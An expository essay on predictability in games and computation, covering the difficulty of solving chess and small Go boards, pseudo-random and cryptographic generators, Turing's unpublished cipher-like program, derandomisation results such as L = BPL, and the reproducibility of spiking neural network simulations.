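Nobody has solved chess in any of the three senses. doc.surf's *Solving chess* reports that tables of perfect endgame play cover positions with up to seven pieces, out of the 32 on the board at the start. Čížek and colleagues describe chess, along with Go and the Japanese game shogi, as "far from being solved". Takizawa suggests that chess might be the next major game to be solved, but thinks solving it may take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

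The solved games allow a very rough estimate of the work needed to solve chess. In checkers, the search for a proof examined about 4,500 times the square root of the number of possible positions, and in Othello about 15,000 times. If chess took 10,000 times the square root of the upper limit on its number of positions, the search would examine about 10²⁷ positions. A million machines, each examining 500 million positions a second, would need about 60,000 years. This estimate rests on only two games, and a new kind of pruning could make it far too high.

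### Chess on larger boards

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied how the work needed to solve chess grows with the size of the board. They considered generalised chess, which is played on n by n boards with more pieces as n increases. They proved that deciding whether White can force a win from a given position is EXPTIME-complete. This means that a program can solve the problem in a time that grows exponentially with the size of the board, and that the problem is at least as hard as any other that can be solved in exponential time. The time hierarchy theorem then implies that no program can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n, such as n³ or n¹⁰⁰.

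This rules out a formula as fast as the one for Nim that would work for every position on boards of every size. It doesn't establish how hard ordinary chess is to solve, because the theorem concerns how solving time grows with board size, and ordinary chess is always played on an eight-by-eight board. *A new metric for evaluating the performance and complexity of computer programs* (2025) notes that complexity theory treats any finite game as taking constant time, however large the constant. Generalised checkers is also EXPTIME-complete, yet Schaeffer and colleagues solved the eight-by-eight game.

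The theorem also concerns arbitrary positions, and the starting position may be much easier to decide. On an n-by-n Hex board, deciding who wins from an arbitrary position is PSPACE-complete, which most experts take to mean that no fast method exists. Strategy stealing still proves who wins from an empty board of any size. Finally, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's version of chess has nothing like the 75-move rule, so its games can last far longer than ordinary ones.

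### Small Go boards and the rules on repetition

Programs that solve games save time by storing the value of each position and looking it up when a different order of moves leads to the same place. In Go, the stored value can be wrong because of the rules on repetition. The positional superko rule forbids any stone placement that would recreate an earlier arrangement of the whole board. A move may therefore be legal after one sequence of moves and illegal after another, so identical boards can have different values.

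Kharma and Schintke proved a set of conditions under which a program can safely reuse a stored result. The most important is that the winner must not need to repeat a position from earlier in the new game. If the loser would need to repeat one, the loser only has one fewer option, so the result still holds. On a three-by-seven board, reusing results in this way cut the search from 664 billion steps to 112 million.

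Their program, using six threads, proved in 16 minutes that Black wins all 25 points on a five-by-five board. The previous best program took 5.25 hours with six processes, but part of the difference is that it ran on a laptop and theirs ran on a server. They also found the first values under positional superko for 23 other boards, 11 of which nobody had solved under any rules. The work grows about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board. They estimate that a six-by-six board, compared with the 19-by-19 board professionals use, would take at least 50 days on one of their machines.

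None of the values in their results is negative, and a version of strategy stealing explains why. Suppose White could always finish ahead. Black could begin by passing. If White also passed, the game would end in a tie. If White placed a stone instead, White would in effect have moved first, and Black could use the strategy that was supposed to win for White.

The value of the four-by-seven board depends on the repetition rule. Under the simpler rules of an earlier solving program, Black captures everything and wins by 28 points, but under positional superko Black wins by only 12. Kharma and Schintke replayed the earlier program's best line of play and found where it fails under positional superko. White can reach a position where Black needs to recapture a stone, but recapturing would recreate an earlier board. Under the simpler rules, passing lifts this ban, so Black recaptures and goes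 on to take White's large group. Under positional superko the ban remains, both players pass, and the game ends with White's group alive.

In chess, by contrast, repetition rules make no difference to the value, as Seven (2026) proved in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*. Chess players count the moves since the last capture or pawn move, and a high count can lead to a draw. A winning position's limit is the highest count at which the player can still force a win. If the winner plays correctly and nobody captures or moves a pawn, the count goes up by one with each move while the position remains winning, so each new position must have a higher limit than the one before. The game therefore cannot return to an earlier position, since that position's limit would be too low. Captures and pawn moves cannot be undone, so a player who can force a win can do it without any repetition.

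### The value and the game that two programs play

In 1956 the physicist and mathematician Martin Kruskal played Los Alamos chess against the computer MANIAC I. Kruskal played White, gave up his queen to make the contest fairer, and won in 38 moves. After his opening move, the machine could have forced checkmate in 21 moves. Predicting the winner from the value of that position would have given the wrong answer, because the program looked only two moves ahead for each side and could not find the winning line.

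A game's value supports a firm prediction only when at least one side plays perfectly. Takizawa's Othello program uses his proof to choose its moves, so we can be sure it will win or draw against anyone. We can't tell which from the value alone, since the program doesn't always exploit an opponent's mistakes. When both players can make mistakes, their ratings are usually a better guide to the result.

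The most reliable way to learn how two programs will play each other is to run them. MANIAC I chose its moves by a fixed calculation, so it would have played the same game against itself every time. Modern programs usually play against a clock, so a slight change in processor speed can give a program time to examine a few more positions and choose a different move. Some programs also use pseudo-random numbers to vary their play. To predict a game reliably, a trial run has to reproduce both the timing and the pseudo-random numbers.

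In a computer-chess forum post, *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, Jouni described games that Stockfish played against itself. With about a minute for each side, 98 per cent were draws, and with about two minutes, all of them were. No two games were the same. In these tests, the result was much easier to predict than the moves.

Jouni concluded that chess was solved, but another forum member replied that draws between programs do not prove that perfect play leads to a draw. Stockfish was playing both sides, so if White has a winning plan too deep for it to find, it would miss the plan as White and never have to face it as Black. The draws are strong evidence of how Stockfish's next game against itself will end, but weaker evidence of how perfect play would end. A draw is still a reasonable guess, since experts expected draws in checkers and Othello before anyone proved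 them.

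## Do pseudo-random numbers differ from chance for someone trying to predict?

A chess program that varies its play with pseudo-random numbers will repeat a game exactly if it starts from the same seed and nothing else changes. An opponent who doesn't have the seed may be no better at guessing those numbers than at guessing dice rolls. Whether pseudo-random numbers are as hard to predict as chance depends on what the predictor knows and how much time and memory the predictor has.

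### A generator with sixteen states

One very small generator multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. In symbols, the rule is x → (5x + 3) mod 16. From the seed 7 it computes 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which leaves a remainder of 6. The full run is

6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7,

and the same sixteen numbers then repeat for ever, because the generator is back at its seed.

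Anyone who has the rule and the seed can work out any number in the sequence without computing all the numbers before it. Two steps turn x into 25x + 18, which has the same remainder as 9x + 2 when divided by 16. Doing this twice gives 81x + 20, which has the same remainder as x + 4. Four steps therefore add 4, and 40 steps add 40. Starting from the seed, 7, this gives 47, which has a remainder of 15.

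Someone who knows neither the rule nor the seed can still predict the sequence better than chance. Even and odd numbers alternate, because multiplying by 5 keeps a number odd or even and adding 3 then switches it. Noticing this improves the chance of guessing the next number from 1 in 16 to 1 in 8. Each number also differs by 8 from the one eight places earlier, so an observer who notices that can predict everything after the first eight numbers. The sequence also uses every number once before repeating any, which 16 fair draws would do only about once in 880,000 tries.

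An outsider who guesses that the rule has the form x → (ax + c) mod 16 needs just three consecutive numbers to predict the next. Suppose they are 6, 1 and 8. The differences between them are −5 and 7, which are 11 and 7 modulo 16. Each difference is a times the one before, modulo 16, so 11a must have remainder 7 when divided by 16, and the only solution from 0 to 15 is a = 5. Then c must be 3, because 5 × 6 + 3 = 33, which has remainder 1. Applying the rule to 8 gives 43, which has remainder 11, so the next number is 11.

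Hiding part of the generator's output makes prediction harder but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the generator prints 1 for each number that is 8 or more and 0 for each smaller number. The run becomes 0011101111000100. The alternation has disappeared, but each bit is still the opposite of the one eight places before.

Larger generators of this kind pass many more tests. The Mersenne Twister, which many programming languages have used as their standard generator, has a state of 19,937 bits and takes longer to repeat than anyone could wait. It is good enough for most scientific simulations. But every bit it outputs is a simple sum of bits in its state, so an observer who records 624 consecutive full output numbers can work out the state and predict the rest. Statistical tests check for certain patterns that chance would rarely produce, and a sequence can pass all of them and still be easy to predict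 for someone who knows how it was made.

### Next-bit unpredictability

Cryptographers need generators that hold up against an opponent who knows the rule and is looking for a way in. Their standard definition specifies everything about the predictor except the method. Somebody picks a secret seed of n bits by tossing fair coins, and the generator stretches it into a longer string of bits b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. The predictor knows the rule and sees the first i bits, but not the seed. The generator is next-bit unpredictable if, for every position i and every predictor P whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n,

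probability that P(b₁ … bᵢ) = bᵢ₊₁ ≤ ½ + ε(n),

where ε(n) eventually becomes smaller than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fraction of this form. The sixteen-state rule would fail at once. A predictor that watches the last binary digit of each number is right every time, not half the time.

The definition covers only next-bit prediction, but in 1982 Andrew Yao showed that a generator that meets it also passes every other feasible test. Suppose a test classifies 1,000 real coin tosses as random 10 percentage points more often than it does 1,000 bits from the generator. If the coin tosses are replaced with generator bits one at a time, from first to last, that rate falls by 10 points over 1,000 steps, so at least one step lowers it by a hundredth of a point or more. The strings before and after that step differ only in whether one bit comes from a coin or the generator, and Yao used the difference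 in the test's results to build a predictor that guesses the generator's bit correctly with a probability of at least 0.5001. So if no fast method can predict any next bit noticeably better than a coin toss, no fast test can distinguish the sequence from chance.

Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub published a well-known candidate in the 1980s. It squares the previous number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number N, and prints only the last binary digit. With N = 11 × 23 = 253 and a starting value of 3, the numbers are 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71, 234, and the printed bits are 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. In real use, N would be the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. Mathematicians have proved that a fast way to predict these bits would give a fast way to find the two primes. No fast way to find them on an ordinary computer is publicly known, but nobody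 has proved that there isn't one.

### Unproved assumptions

Anyone with enough time can, in principle, predict any generator with a short seed by trying every seed and keeping those that reproduce the bits seen so far. A 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine testing 10¹⁸ a second would take about 11 trillion years to try them all. Next-bit unpredictability is the claim that nobody can do very much better than this search.

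Nobody has proved that any generator meets this definition. A proof would settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Seeds are quick to check, since one can run the generator and compare its output with the observed numbers. If P equals NP, seeds are also quick to find, and no generator meets the definition. Proving that P and NP differ would not be enough, because it would show only that some problem is hard in some cases, while a generator has to be hard to predict for nearly every seed.

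Most experts expect the assumptions to hold. On 24 November, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96 per cent in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 per cent a few weeks earlier, then raised it when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a related algebraic conjecture.

He lowered it because of the exponential-time hypothesis, a 1999 assumption about the hardness of 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis is that every method for solving it takes time that grows at least as fast as 2 to the power cn for n variables, where c is a fixed positive number. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two complexity theorists, describes OpenAI's October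 proof that the hypothesis is false. The new method's exponent grows like n log log n/√(log n), which is slightly slower than n. Its running time still outgrows every fixed power of n, so the method is far too slow to affect the definition of unpredictability. But researchers had derived many other hardness results from the hypothesis, and its failure is a reason to treat the remaining assumptions as well-supported guesses.

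### Turing's short program

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing noted that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine contains a random element, since its designer could get a similar effect by "making the choices depend on the digits of the decimal for π". These digits look random in every test people have tried, but they are unpredictable only while nobody guesses their source. Suppose a machine starts somewhere in the first million digits and reads on from there. An observer who suspects this can search those digits for the last twelve the machine used. A wrong position has only about a 1 in 10¹² chance of matching all twelve, so the search will almost certainly find the right one, and the observer can then predict every later choice.

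Turing's better-known example from the same paper was a program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to an untried number. He thought that even "a reasonable time, say a thousand years" would not be enough.

*Turing's Wager?* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 2023) traces Turing's program back to a discussion at Manchester University on 27 October 1949. The philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi had argued that a machine is fully specifiable and a mind is not. Turing answered that the mind's not having been specified yet doesn't show that it can't be. His program was a counterexample to that reasoning, because outsiders would find it impossible to specify even though he had written the specification himself. In the 1950 paper he used it against a similar argument,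 that people cannot be machines because no laws govern everything they do. He replied that failing to find such laws is poor evidence that there are none.

Turing never published the program. Copeland and Proudfoot suggest that it simulated a cipher machine, since he had broken German ciphers during the war and was by then a consultant to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Their model is the machine that British codebreakers called Tunny, which the German army used for its most important messages. Tunny turned each letter into five bits and added five bits of its own, using addition in which 1 + 1 = 0, so 01101 plus 00100 is 01001. Adding the same five bits again restores the letter, so the receiver needed only an identical machine with identical settings.

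The bits that Tunny added came from rotating wheels with pins around their edges. Each pin either stuck out, giving a 1, or did not, giving a 0. The wartime machine had twelve wheels, but two only made some of the others move irregularly, which turned out to be a weakness. Turing's former colleagues Jack Good and Donald Michie judged that Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, would very probably never have broken a version with only the other ten wheels.

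Copeland and Proudfoot check whether a ten-wheel machine would fit what Turing wrote:

- He said the program used 1,000 units of storage. A unit held 40 bits, so it had 40,000 bits altogether.
- The ten wheels had 41, 31, 29, 26, 23, 43, 47, 51, 53 and 59 pins, 403 in all. Storing one bit for each pin setting leaves more than 39,000 bits for instructions and working space.
- Most instructions took 1.8 milliseconds, so the computer could carry out about 1,000 of them in the two seconds before it replied.

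The pins could be set in 2⁴⁰³ ways, or about 2 × 10¹²¹. No two wheel lengths share a factor, so the wheels would return to their starting position only after 7 × 10¹⁵ letters.

These numbers show that such a program would fit, but a plain ten-wheel machine would not have survived Turing's challenge for long. Observers of his program saw both the number that went in and the reply, and adding the two together reveals the bits the wheels supplied. Consider the pair of wheels with 41 and 43 pins, which together supply the first of the five bits, and write k(t) for that bit at step t. The 41-pin wheel gives the same bit at steps t and t + 41, and again at t + 43 and t + 84. The 43-pin wheel gives the same bit at t and t + 43, and again at t + 41 and t + 84. Everything cancels in pairs, so

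k(t) + k(t+41) + k(t+43) + k(t+84) = 0.

Any three of these bits determine the fourth. The other four pairs of wheels obey similar rules over shorter distances, so an observer who suspected this design could predict every letter after the first 84. If the program instead returned its wheels to the same position before each number, the observer could predict every later reply from a single one. The codebreakers at Bletchley Park had a much harder task than this observer, because nobody there had seen the machine and they usually had only the enciphered text.

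The sixteen figures are also a puzzle. If they were binary, as Copeland and Proudfoot assume in an example, there were only 65,536 possible inputs. At two seconds each, someone could have tried them all in about 36 hours, so the program could hardly have stayed unpredictable for a thousand years if it always gave the same reply to the same number. Turing may have meant decimal figures, or the wheels may have kept turning between replies. He may also have combined the bits in a more complicated way than Tunny did. Copeland and Proudfoot allow for changes of this sort but say it is now impossible to reconstruct them. A cipher program of some kind remains the most plausible guess.

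### "Turing's Wager"

In 2017 Thwaites and three co-authors used the program to argue that a mathematical description of the human brain is a very long way off. They attributed the argument to Turing and called it Turing's Wager. Copeland and Proudfoot found nothing like it in his writings, and set it out as follows:

1. It would take at least 1,000 years to work out the calculations in Turing's program.
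2. The calculations in the brain are far more complicated than those in the program.
3. Therefore it would take well over 1,000 years to work out the calculations in the brain.

Copeland and Proudfoot prove that this argument is invalid by describing a possible case in which both premises are true and the conclusion is false. Suppose the program simulates a cipher machine, which is designed to prevent observers from working out what it does. A more complicated system not designed for secrecy might be much easier to analyse. In that case the program takes 1,000 years to work out and the brain takes less, although the brain does far more calculation.

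A spreadsheet that adds up a million numbers does more arithmetic for each answer than Turing's program could do in two seconds, but an observer can soon learn how it works by changing one number at a time and watching the total. The time needed to understand a system depends on how its parts affect the output, and in a good cipher every part affects the whole output.

The conclusion could still be true for other reasons. Brains are hard to study, and they faced no evolutionary pressure to be easy to interpret. But neuroscientists can record signals inside a brain, whereas Turing challenged people to work from the replies alone, so his program doesn't help us estimate how long neuroscientists will need.

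### Would real chance improve a chess program?

In a 2002 essay on determinism, Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett imagined two chess programs, A and B, playing each other repeatedly on one computer. A pseudo-random number generator varies their play, so no two games are alike. But the computer is deterministic, so restarting it with the same seed replays the entire series move for move.

Suppose A wins most of the games. The seed and the rules fix each win, but saying that A looks further ahead or judges positions more accurately explains its success better than a list of machine states. That explanation would still hold with a different seed. Taylor and Dennett argue that when we ask whether A could have castled in a game it lost, we also want to know what it does in slightly different circumstances, which we can't learn by replaying the identical game.

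Dennett also argues that real randomness would add nothing useful. If the programs took their numbers from radioactive decay, the series would never repeat, but A would not play better or have more opportunities. He thinks the same of human deliberation. We may need ideas to come to mind in a varied and unplanned order to choose well among them, but he sees no benefit in that variety coming from real chance.

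The theory of cryptographic generators supports him on a program's results. Suppose A scored 60 per cent with real random numbers and 55 per cent with pseudo-random ones. Anyone could then tell the two sources apart by playing a long match and counting A's wins, so the generator would fail that test. A generator that is next-bit unpredictable passes every feasible test, so with a long enough secret seed no such gap can appear. The same argument applies to any other process that runs in a reasonable time and produces a measurable result. It depends on the unproved assumption that such generators exist.

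A poor generator can make a program's behaviour differ noticeably from chance. If a program used the sixteen-state rule to choose between two openings, taking one for even numbers and the other for odd, it would alternate between them. An opponent could exploit this pattern. Even if none did, the program would always play the same opening with White if colours also alternated.

Russell Standish, an Australian researcher in artificial life, had a theoretical reason to expect pseudo-random and truly random numbers to give different results in Tierra, a simulation of evolution that the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990. In Tierra, short programs copy themselves in a computer's memory and compete for space and processor time, with random changes to their instructions acting as mutations. Standish pointed out that a deterministic rule cannot create information. The program, the seed and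 the number of steps determine Tierra's entire state, so a description of those three fully describes the state, however complex it looks. Truly random mutations are not limited in this way, so he replaced Tierra's pseudo-random number generator with one that draws on unpredictable variations in the computer's hardware, and compared how complex the evolved programs became.

His comparison was preliminary and did not settle the question. The limit he described is real, but it concerns the shortest possible description of the state, which no procedure can find in general. The complexity he could measure is a different quantity, which a program can compute in a reasonable time. Measuring it is therefore another feasible test, and a cryptographic generator would pass it. If a larger experiment found that evolution in Tierra goes further with hardware randomness, the most likely explanation would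 be a flaw in the ordinary generator. Repeating the runs with a cryptographic generator would test that explanation.

### When somebody else may have the seed

Dennett also compared two lotteries. In one, the organisers draw the winning ticket after selling all the tickets. In the other, they draw it beforehand and lock the stub in a safe. Buyers have the same chance of winning in both, so he saw no reason to prefer the first. Starting a program from a secret seed is like holding the second lottery, because the result already exists but nobody knows it.

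A lottery whose winning ticket is drawn before sales and locked in a safe is as fair as one drawn after sales only while the safe stays shut. A dishonest clerk who opens the safe can see which ticket wins before buying one, which is impossible if the draw hasn't happened yet. Pseudo-random numbers carry the same risk whenever an opponent or an eavesdropper wants to know what comes next.

In 1999, researchers at Reliable Software Technologies examined the shuffling program that several online poker sites used. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, but the program's seed had only 32 bits, so it could produce at most 4.3 billion of them. The program also set the seed from the number of milliseconds since midnight, which cut the possibilities to 86.4 million. By matching their clock to the site's, the researchers reduced these to about 200,000. A player who knew his own two cards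 and the first three on the table could then check every remaining seed in moments. This would reveal everybody's hand and all the cards still to come, even though the shuffles might have looked fair to the other players.

A longer and better-chosen seed would have stopped this attack, and a cryptographic generator would have made others much harder. Real randomness can give a stronger guarantee. If two people share a list of real coin tosses as long as their message, and add one toss to each bit as Tunny did, an eavesdropper learns nothing about the content however much computing power she has. For any five enciphered bits, each of the 32 possible five-bit groups is equally likely to be the original, because exactly one set of five tosses would turn that group into the enciphered bits. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a shorter key cannot give this guarantee. If the seed is short,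 the eavesdropper could in principle try every possible seed and see which one produces a readable message.

The guarantee requires the two people to exchange and protect one secret bit for every bit they will ever send. It also fails if somebody copies the list. Recorded coin tosses are as fixed as a seed, and Dennett's clerk could look them up in the same way, but they have the advantage that nobody can calculate them from anything shorter.

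### Observers with very little memory

Mathematicians have proved that pseudo-random numbers work as well as chance against predictors that can run for a long time but have very little memory. They proved this without assuming that any problem is hard to solve. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, contrasts this with programs that have limited time, for which the known results depend on unproved assumptions.

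Memory is very small in this sense if it grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. A program searching a maze of a million rooms, for example, needs 20 bits to record the number of the room it is in. With a few such numbers it can store its location, its destination and how many steps it has taken, but not which rooms it has visited. It can still wander at random to test whether two rooms are connected. If there is a route, the walk will almost certainly find it within a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the number of rooms.

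In the early 1990s Noam Nisan constructed a generator that could replace the coin tosses in any program of this kind. According to *Simulating Space Bounded Read-k PTMs with Space Bounded Read-Once PTMs* (Cheng, Huang and Wu, 2026), the generator's seed needs a number of bits proportional to (log n)², where n is the input's length. For an input of a million bits, this is 400 times some constant. The program is right almost exactly as often as it would be with real coins, because it reads each bit once and has too little memory to detect a pattern.

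Trying every one of Nisan's seeds removes chance, but keeping count of them takes (log n)² bits, more memory than the original program had. Researchers spent three decades trying to reduce this. The conjecture, written L = BPL, is that a program never needs more than a constant factor of extra memory to do without randomness, as Hoza explains in *Recent Progress on Derandomizing Space-Bounded Computation*. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that programs with as little memory as the original can solve without chance, and BPL is the class they can solve with coin tosses, in a reasonable time and with at least a two-thirds probability of being right.

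OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of L = BPL on 6 October 2026. Nine days later, Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) noted that the company had added a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the conjecture had never been in serious doubt, although a community of researchers had been working to prove it.

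*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes how the proof works without a better generator. The proof starts from a map of every situation the program can be in, with the probability of moving from each to the next. Solving a system of linear equations gives the chance that the program ends with "yes". Since the program is right at least two-thirds of the time, an approximate solution is enough to tell which answer is correct. The difficulty is calculating it without enough memory to store the map. The method corrects the probabilities in stages. Each stage makes the largest remaining probabilities much smaller and at most doubles the number of situations to consider, until what is left is easy to handle.

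The method computes the odds without predicting any individual toss. Knowing that a player has a 70 per cent chance of winning a dice game doesn't reveal the next throw. L = BPL shows that a certain class of questions can be answered without chance, but it doesn't help anyone guess a secret seed. The result is stronger than Dennett's claim that pseudo-random numbers would do as well as chance, but it applies to a much narrower range of tasks.

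According to Xie, the version of the theorem checked in Lean covers only programs that toss fresh coins at each step and always finish in a reasonable time. A program that can reread earlier tosses has, in effect, a long random record that doesn't count towards its memory. Cheng and colleagues extended the result to programs that read each toss up to a fixed number of times. For programs that can reread tosses without limit, researchers can remove the randomness only by assuming that certain problems are hard. L = BPL also leaves open whether P = BPP, the corresponding question for fast programs with plenty of memory. Chess programs, evolution simulations and codebreakers' computers all have far more memory than the theorem allows.

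### New methods of attack

By 1938, as Copeland and Proudfoot recount, Polish codebreakers were reading about 75 per cent of the Enigma messages they intercepted, even though the German army thought the cipher machine almost unbreakable. The army was judging Enigma by the codebreaking methods it knew about, and the Poles kept their better method secret.

AI systems have recently begun to find such methods. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported improved attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other applied to a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher in which sender and receiver share one key. Full AES scrambles its input in at least ten rounds, and cryptographers often test attacks on versions with fewer. A common type of pseudo-random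 number generator encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with AES under a secret key, so a practical attack on full AES could make that generator predictable. The reported attack did not extend to full AES, and neither finding affected any system in use.

Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies describe these as flaws in the underlying mathematics that "have always existed". They don't name the affected algorithms or explain the methods, and they say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public. The newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

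The statement does not show that any particular pseudo-random number generator has become predictable, since the weaknesses may concern signatures, key exchange or something else. It does show how a scheme's security can change while the scheme stays the same. In December the algorithms were the same as a year earlier and gave the same outputs for each key. But a small group of people had learned a method that made it easier for them to do something still out of reach for most attackers.

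A claim that a sequence is unpredictable in practice therefore needs to specify a date as well as a predictor. For secrets, the relevant date can be long after the message was sent, because an eavesdropper may have kept encrypted traffic recorded years ago and can try each new method on it. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

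## Can the run of a simulated neural network be foreseen?

A brain simulation is a program that computes the activity of model neurons connected like those in all or part of a brain. Most such programs use pseudo-random numbers, but the seed doesn't need to be secret. The researchers choose it, and they also know the rules, the starting state and every input. So if they can't foresee what the simulation will do, it isn't because they lack information, as someone without the key to a cipher does.

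### A neuron that adds, leaks and fires

A nerve cell receives short electrical pulses, called spikes, from other cells through junctions called synapses. Each spike pushes the cell's voltage up or down a little, and the voltage then leaks back towards its resting level. If enough spikes arrive close together, the voltage reaches a threshold and the cell sends a spike of its own. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest widely used models, includes only these steps and a reset of the voltage after each spike the cell sends. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes models ranging from this simple kind to the Hodgkin-Huxley type, which tracks the channels that carry electric current through the cell's membrane.

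A toy version needs only a level, v, which starts at 0. At each step v halves, which is the leak. It then rises by 1 if a pseudo-random number is below 4, which stands for an incoming spike. If v has reached 1.6, the neuron fires and v returns to 0. The numbers can come from the sixteen-state rule x → (5x + 3) mod 16. With seed 7, the run goes as follows:

```
step    number    level v
 1        6       0
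 2        1       1
 3        8       0.5
 4       11       0.25
 ...              (v keeps halving)
10        9       0.004
11        0       1.002
12        3       1.501
13        2       1.750    spike
```

The neuron first fires at step 13, and it will do so on every run with this seed. With seed 0, the first two numbers are 3 and 2, which raise v to 1.5, just short of the threshold. The next four are all 4 or more, so v drains away, and the neuron doesn't fire until step 18.

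The run is fully determined, but the way to find the number 13 is to compute the steps. There are only sixteen states, so one pass through the cycle gives the step of the first spike for every seed. These steps range from 3 to 18, with one seed for each. After its first spike, the neuron fires once every 16 steps, whatever the seed. Somebody who knows the rules but not the seed therefore has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing the step of the first spike, but can state the long-run firing rate exactly.

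Nobody can list the states of a full-sized generator like this. Some generators let you jump ahead, which would help with a single leaky neuron because old input soon stops mattering. Ten halvings reduce it to less than a thousandth. To find the neuron's level at step one million, you could jump to a few dozen steps earlier and compute from there, and you would nearly always be right. In a network, however, most of a neuron's input is spikes from other neurons, and jumping ahead in the generator doesn't supply those.

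### Where simulations draw random numbers

The documentation of NEST, a widely used program for simulating networks of spiking neurons, lists several uses of pseudo-random numbers, and more detailed models add others:

- They choose the wiring. A model may specify that each neuron connects to 100 others, for example, and leave the generator to pick which.
- They set starting values, such as each neuron's voltage, so that the neurons don't all begin in step.
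- They supply background input, a stream of irregular spikes that stands for the parts of the brain outside the model.
- They decide whether a synapse works. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, cite estimates that one common type of connection in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, transmits about half of the spikes that reach a synapse in a slice of tissue, and perhaps a tenth in a living brain.
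- They open and close ion channels, the pores that carry current across the membrane. In the same model, 1,137 of the 31,346 neurons have channels that do this irregularly.

For background input alone, NEST's developers allow four random numbers per neuron in each 0.1-millisecond step. At that rate, a thousand neurons would use about four billion in 100 simulated seconds.

### Repeating a run on different machines

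In July 2023, a user asked the NEST mailing list why his results seemed to depend on how he had divided the work. Plesser (2023) replied for the project that two runs with the same seed and the same number of parallel processes must give identical results, "otherwise something is wrong with the simulator".

This takes some organising when many processors share the work. If they all drew from one stream of random numbers, they would have to wait for one another, and the number each neuron received could depend on which processor drew first. NEST avoids this by assigning neurons in turn to a fixed number of "virtual processes". With four of them, neuron 10 goes to process 2, because 10 divided by 4 leaves a remainder of 2. Each virtual process has its own stream of random numbers, and the user's single seed determines the seeds of all the streams. The neurons therefore receive the same random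 numbers whether one processor handles all four virtual processes or four processors handle one each.

NEST's *Guide to parallel computing* demonstrates this with a chain of four neurons, the first of which receives random spikes. The script always uses four virtual processes, but runs them on one, two and then four real processes. A file comparison shows the same spikes each time.

Repeating a run takes more than the same seed. If the user changes the number of virtual processes from four to eight, neurons draw from different random-number streams, so the same seed produces a different run. The compiler matters too, because different compilers come with standard libraries that have their own methods of turning a generator's raw output into, for example, a bell-shaped spread of voltages. A new version of the simulator can also change the result. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks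 using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) introduced a faster way to wire up a network across many graphics processors, and this method builds a different network from the same seed.

### Sums that depend on their order

A simulation can also fail to repeat when the random numbers are all the same, because of how computers add. They usually store a number to about 16 significant digits and round after every operation. On a typical machine,

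(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001, but

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.

A model neuron that fires when its total input exceeds 0.6 would fire with the first sum and stay silent with the second.

A graphics processor may add a neuron's inputs in whatever order its parallel threads finish. Turner and Nowotny (2015), in *Estimating numerical error in neural network simulations on Graphics Processing Units*, repeated one simulation of 10,000 neurons on such a processor, with the same program and data in every run. One neuron's voltage differed visibly between runs after 190 milliseconds of simulated time, and widely after 210. The program was not deterministic in the strict sense, because its code did not specify the order of addition and the hardware used a different order each time.

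On an ordinary processor the order of operations is normally fixed, but it can change when somebody rewrites the program. In *Mitigating Computer Limitations in Replicating Numerical Simulations of a Neural Network Model*, Lopes, Oliveira and colleagues (2022) simulated 8 seconds of a 100-neuron network in versions that should all have given the same result. They varied the order in which the program added the neurons' inputs, the programming language, and the operating system. Most versions diverged noticeably within about two seconds. The C++ and Python versions matched on the same operating system after the team forced both to do every operation in the same order.

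Lopes and colleagues got the C++ and Python versions to agree throughout by calculating with 100 digits, which lengthened the C++ run on Linux from 34 seconds to nearly ten hours. The extra digits probably only delay the disagreement. With ordinary arithmetic, the differences grew from around the sixteenth decimal place to the sixth in about two seconds. If they kept growing at that rate, 100 digits would keep the versions in agreement for about 20 seconds.

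In *Reproducing Polychronization*, Pauli, Weidel and colleagues (2018) rebuilt a 1,000-neuron model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich in the NEST simulator, with the original's wiring, starting voltages and background input. After they had corrected the larger mismatches, the two programs could produce identical spikes for several hours of simulation and then diverge completely. One of the remaining causes was that they had written 0.04 × v × v + 5 × v where Izhikevich had (0.04 × v + 5) × v. These expressions are algebraically equal, but on a computer their results can differ in the last digit. Once every such operation was in the original order, the programs agreed for the full five simulated hours.

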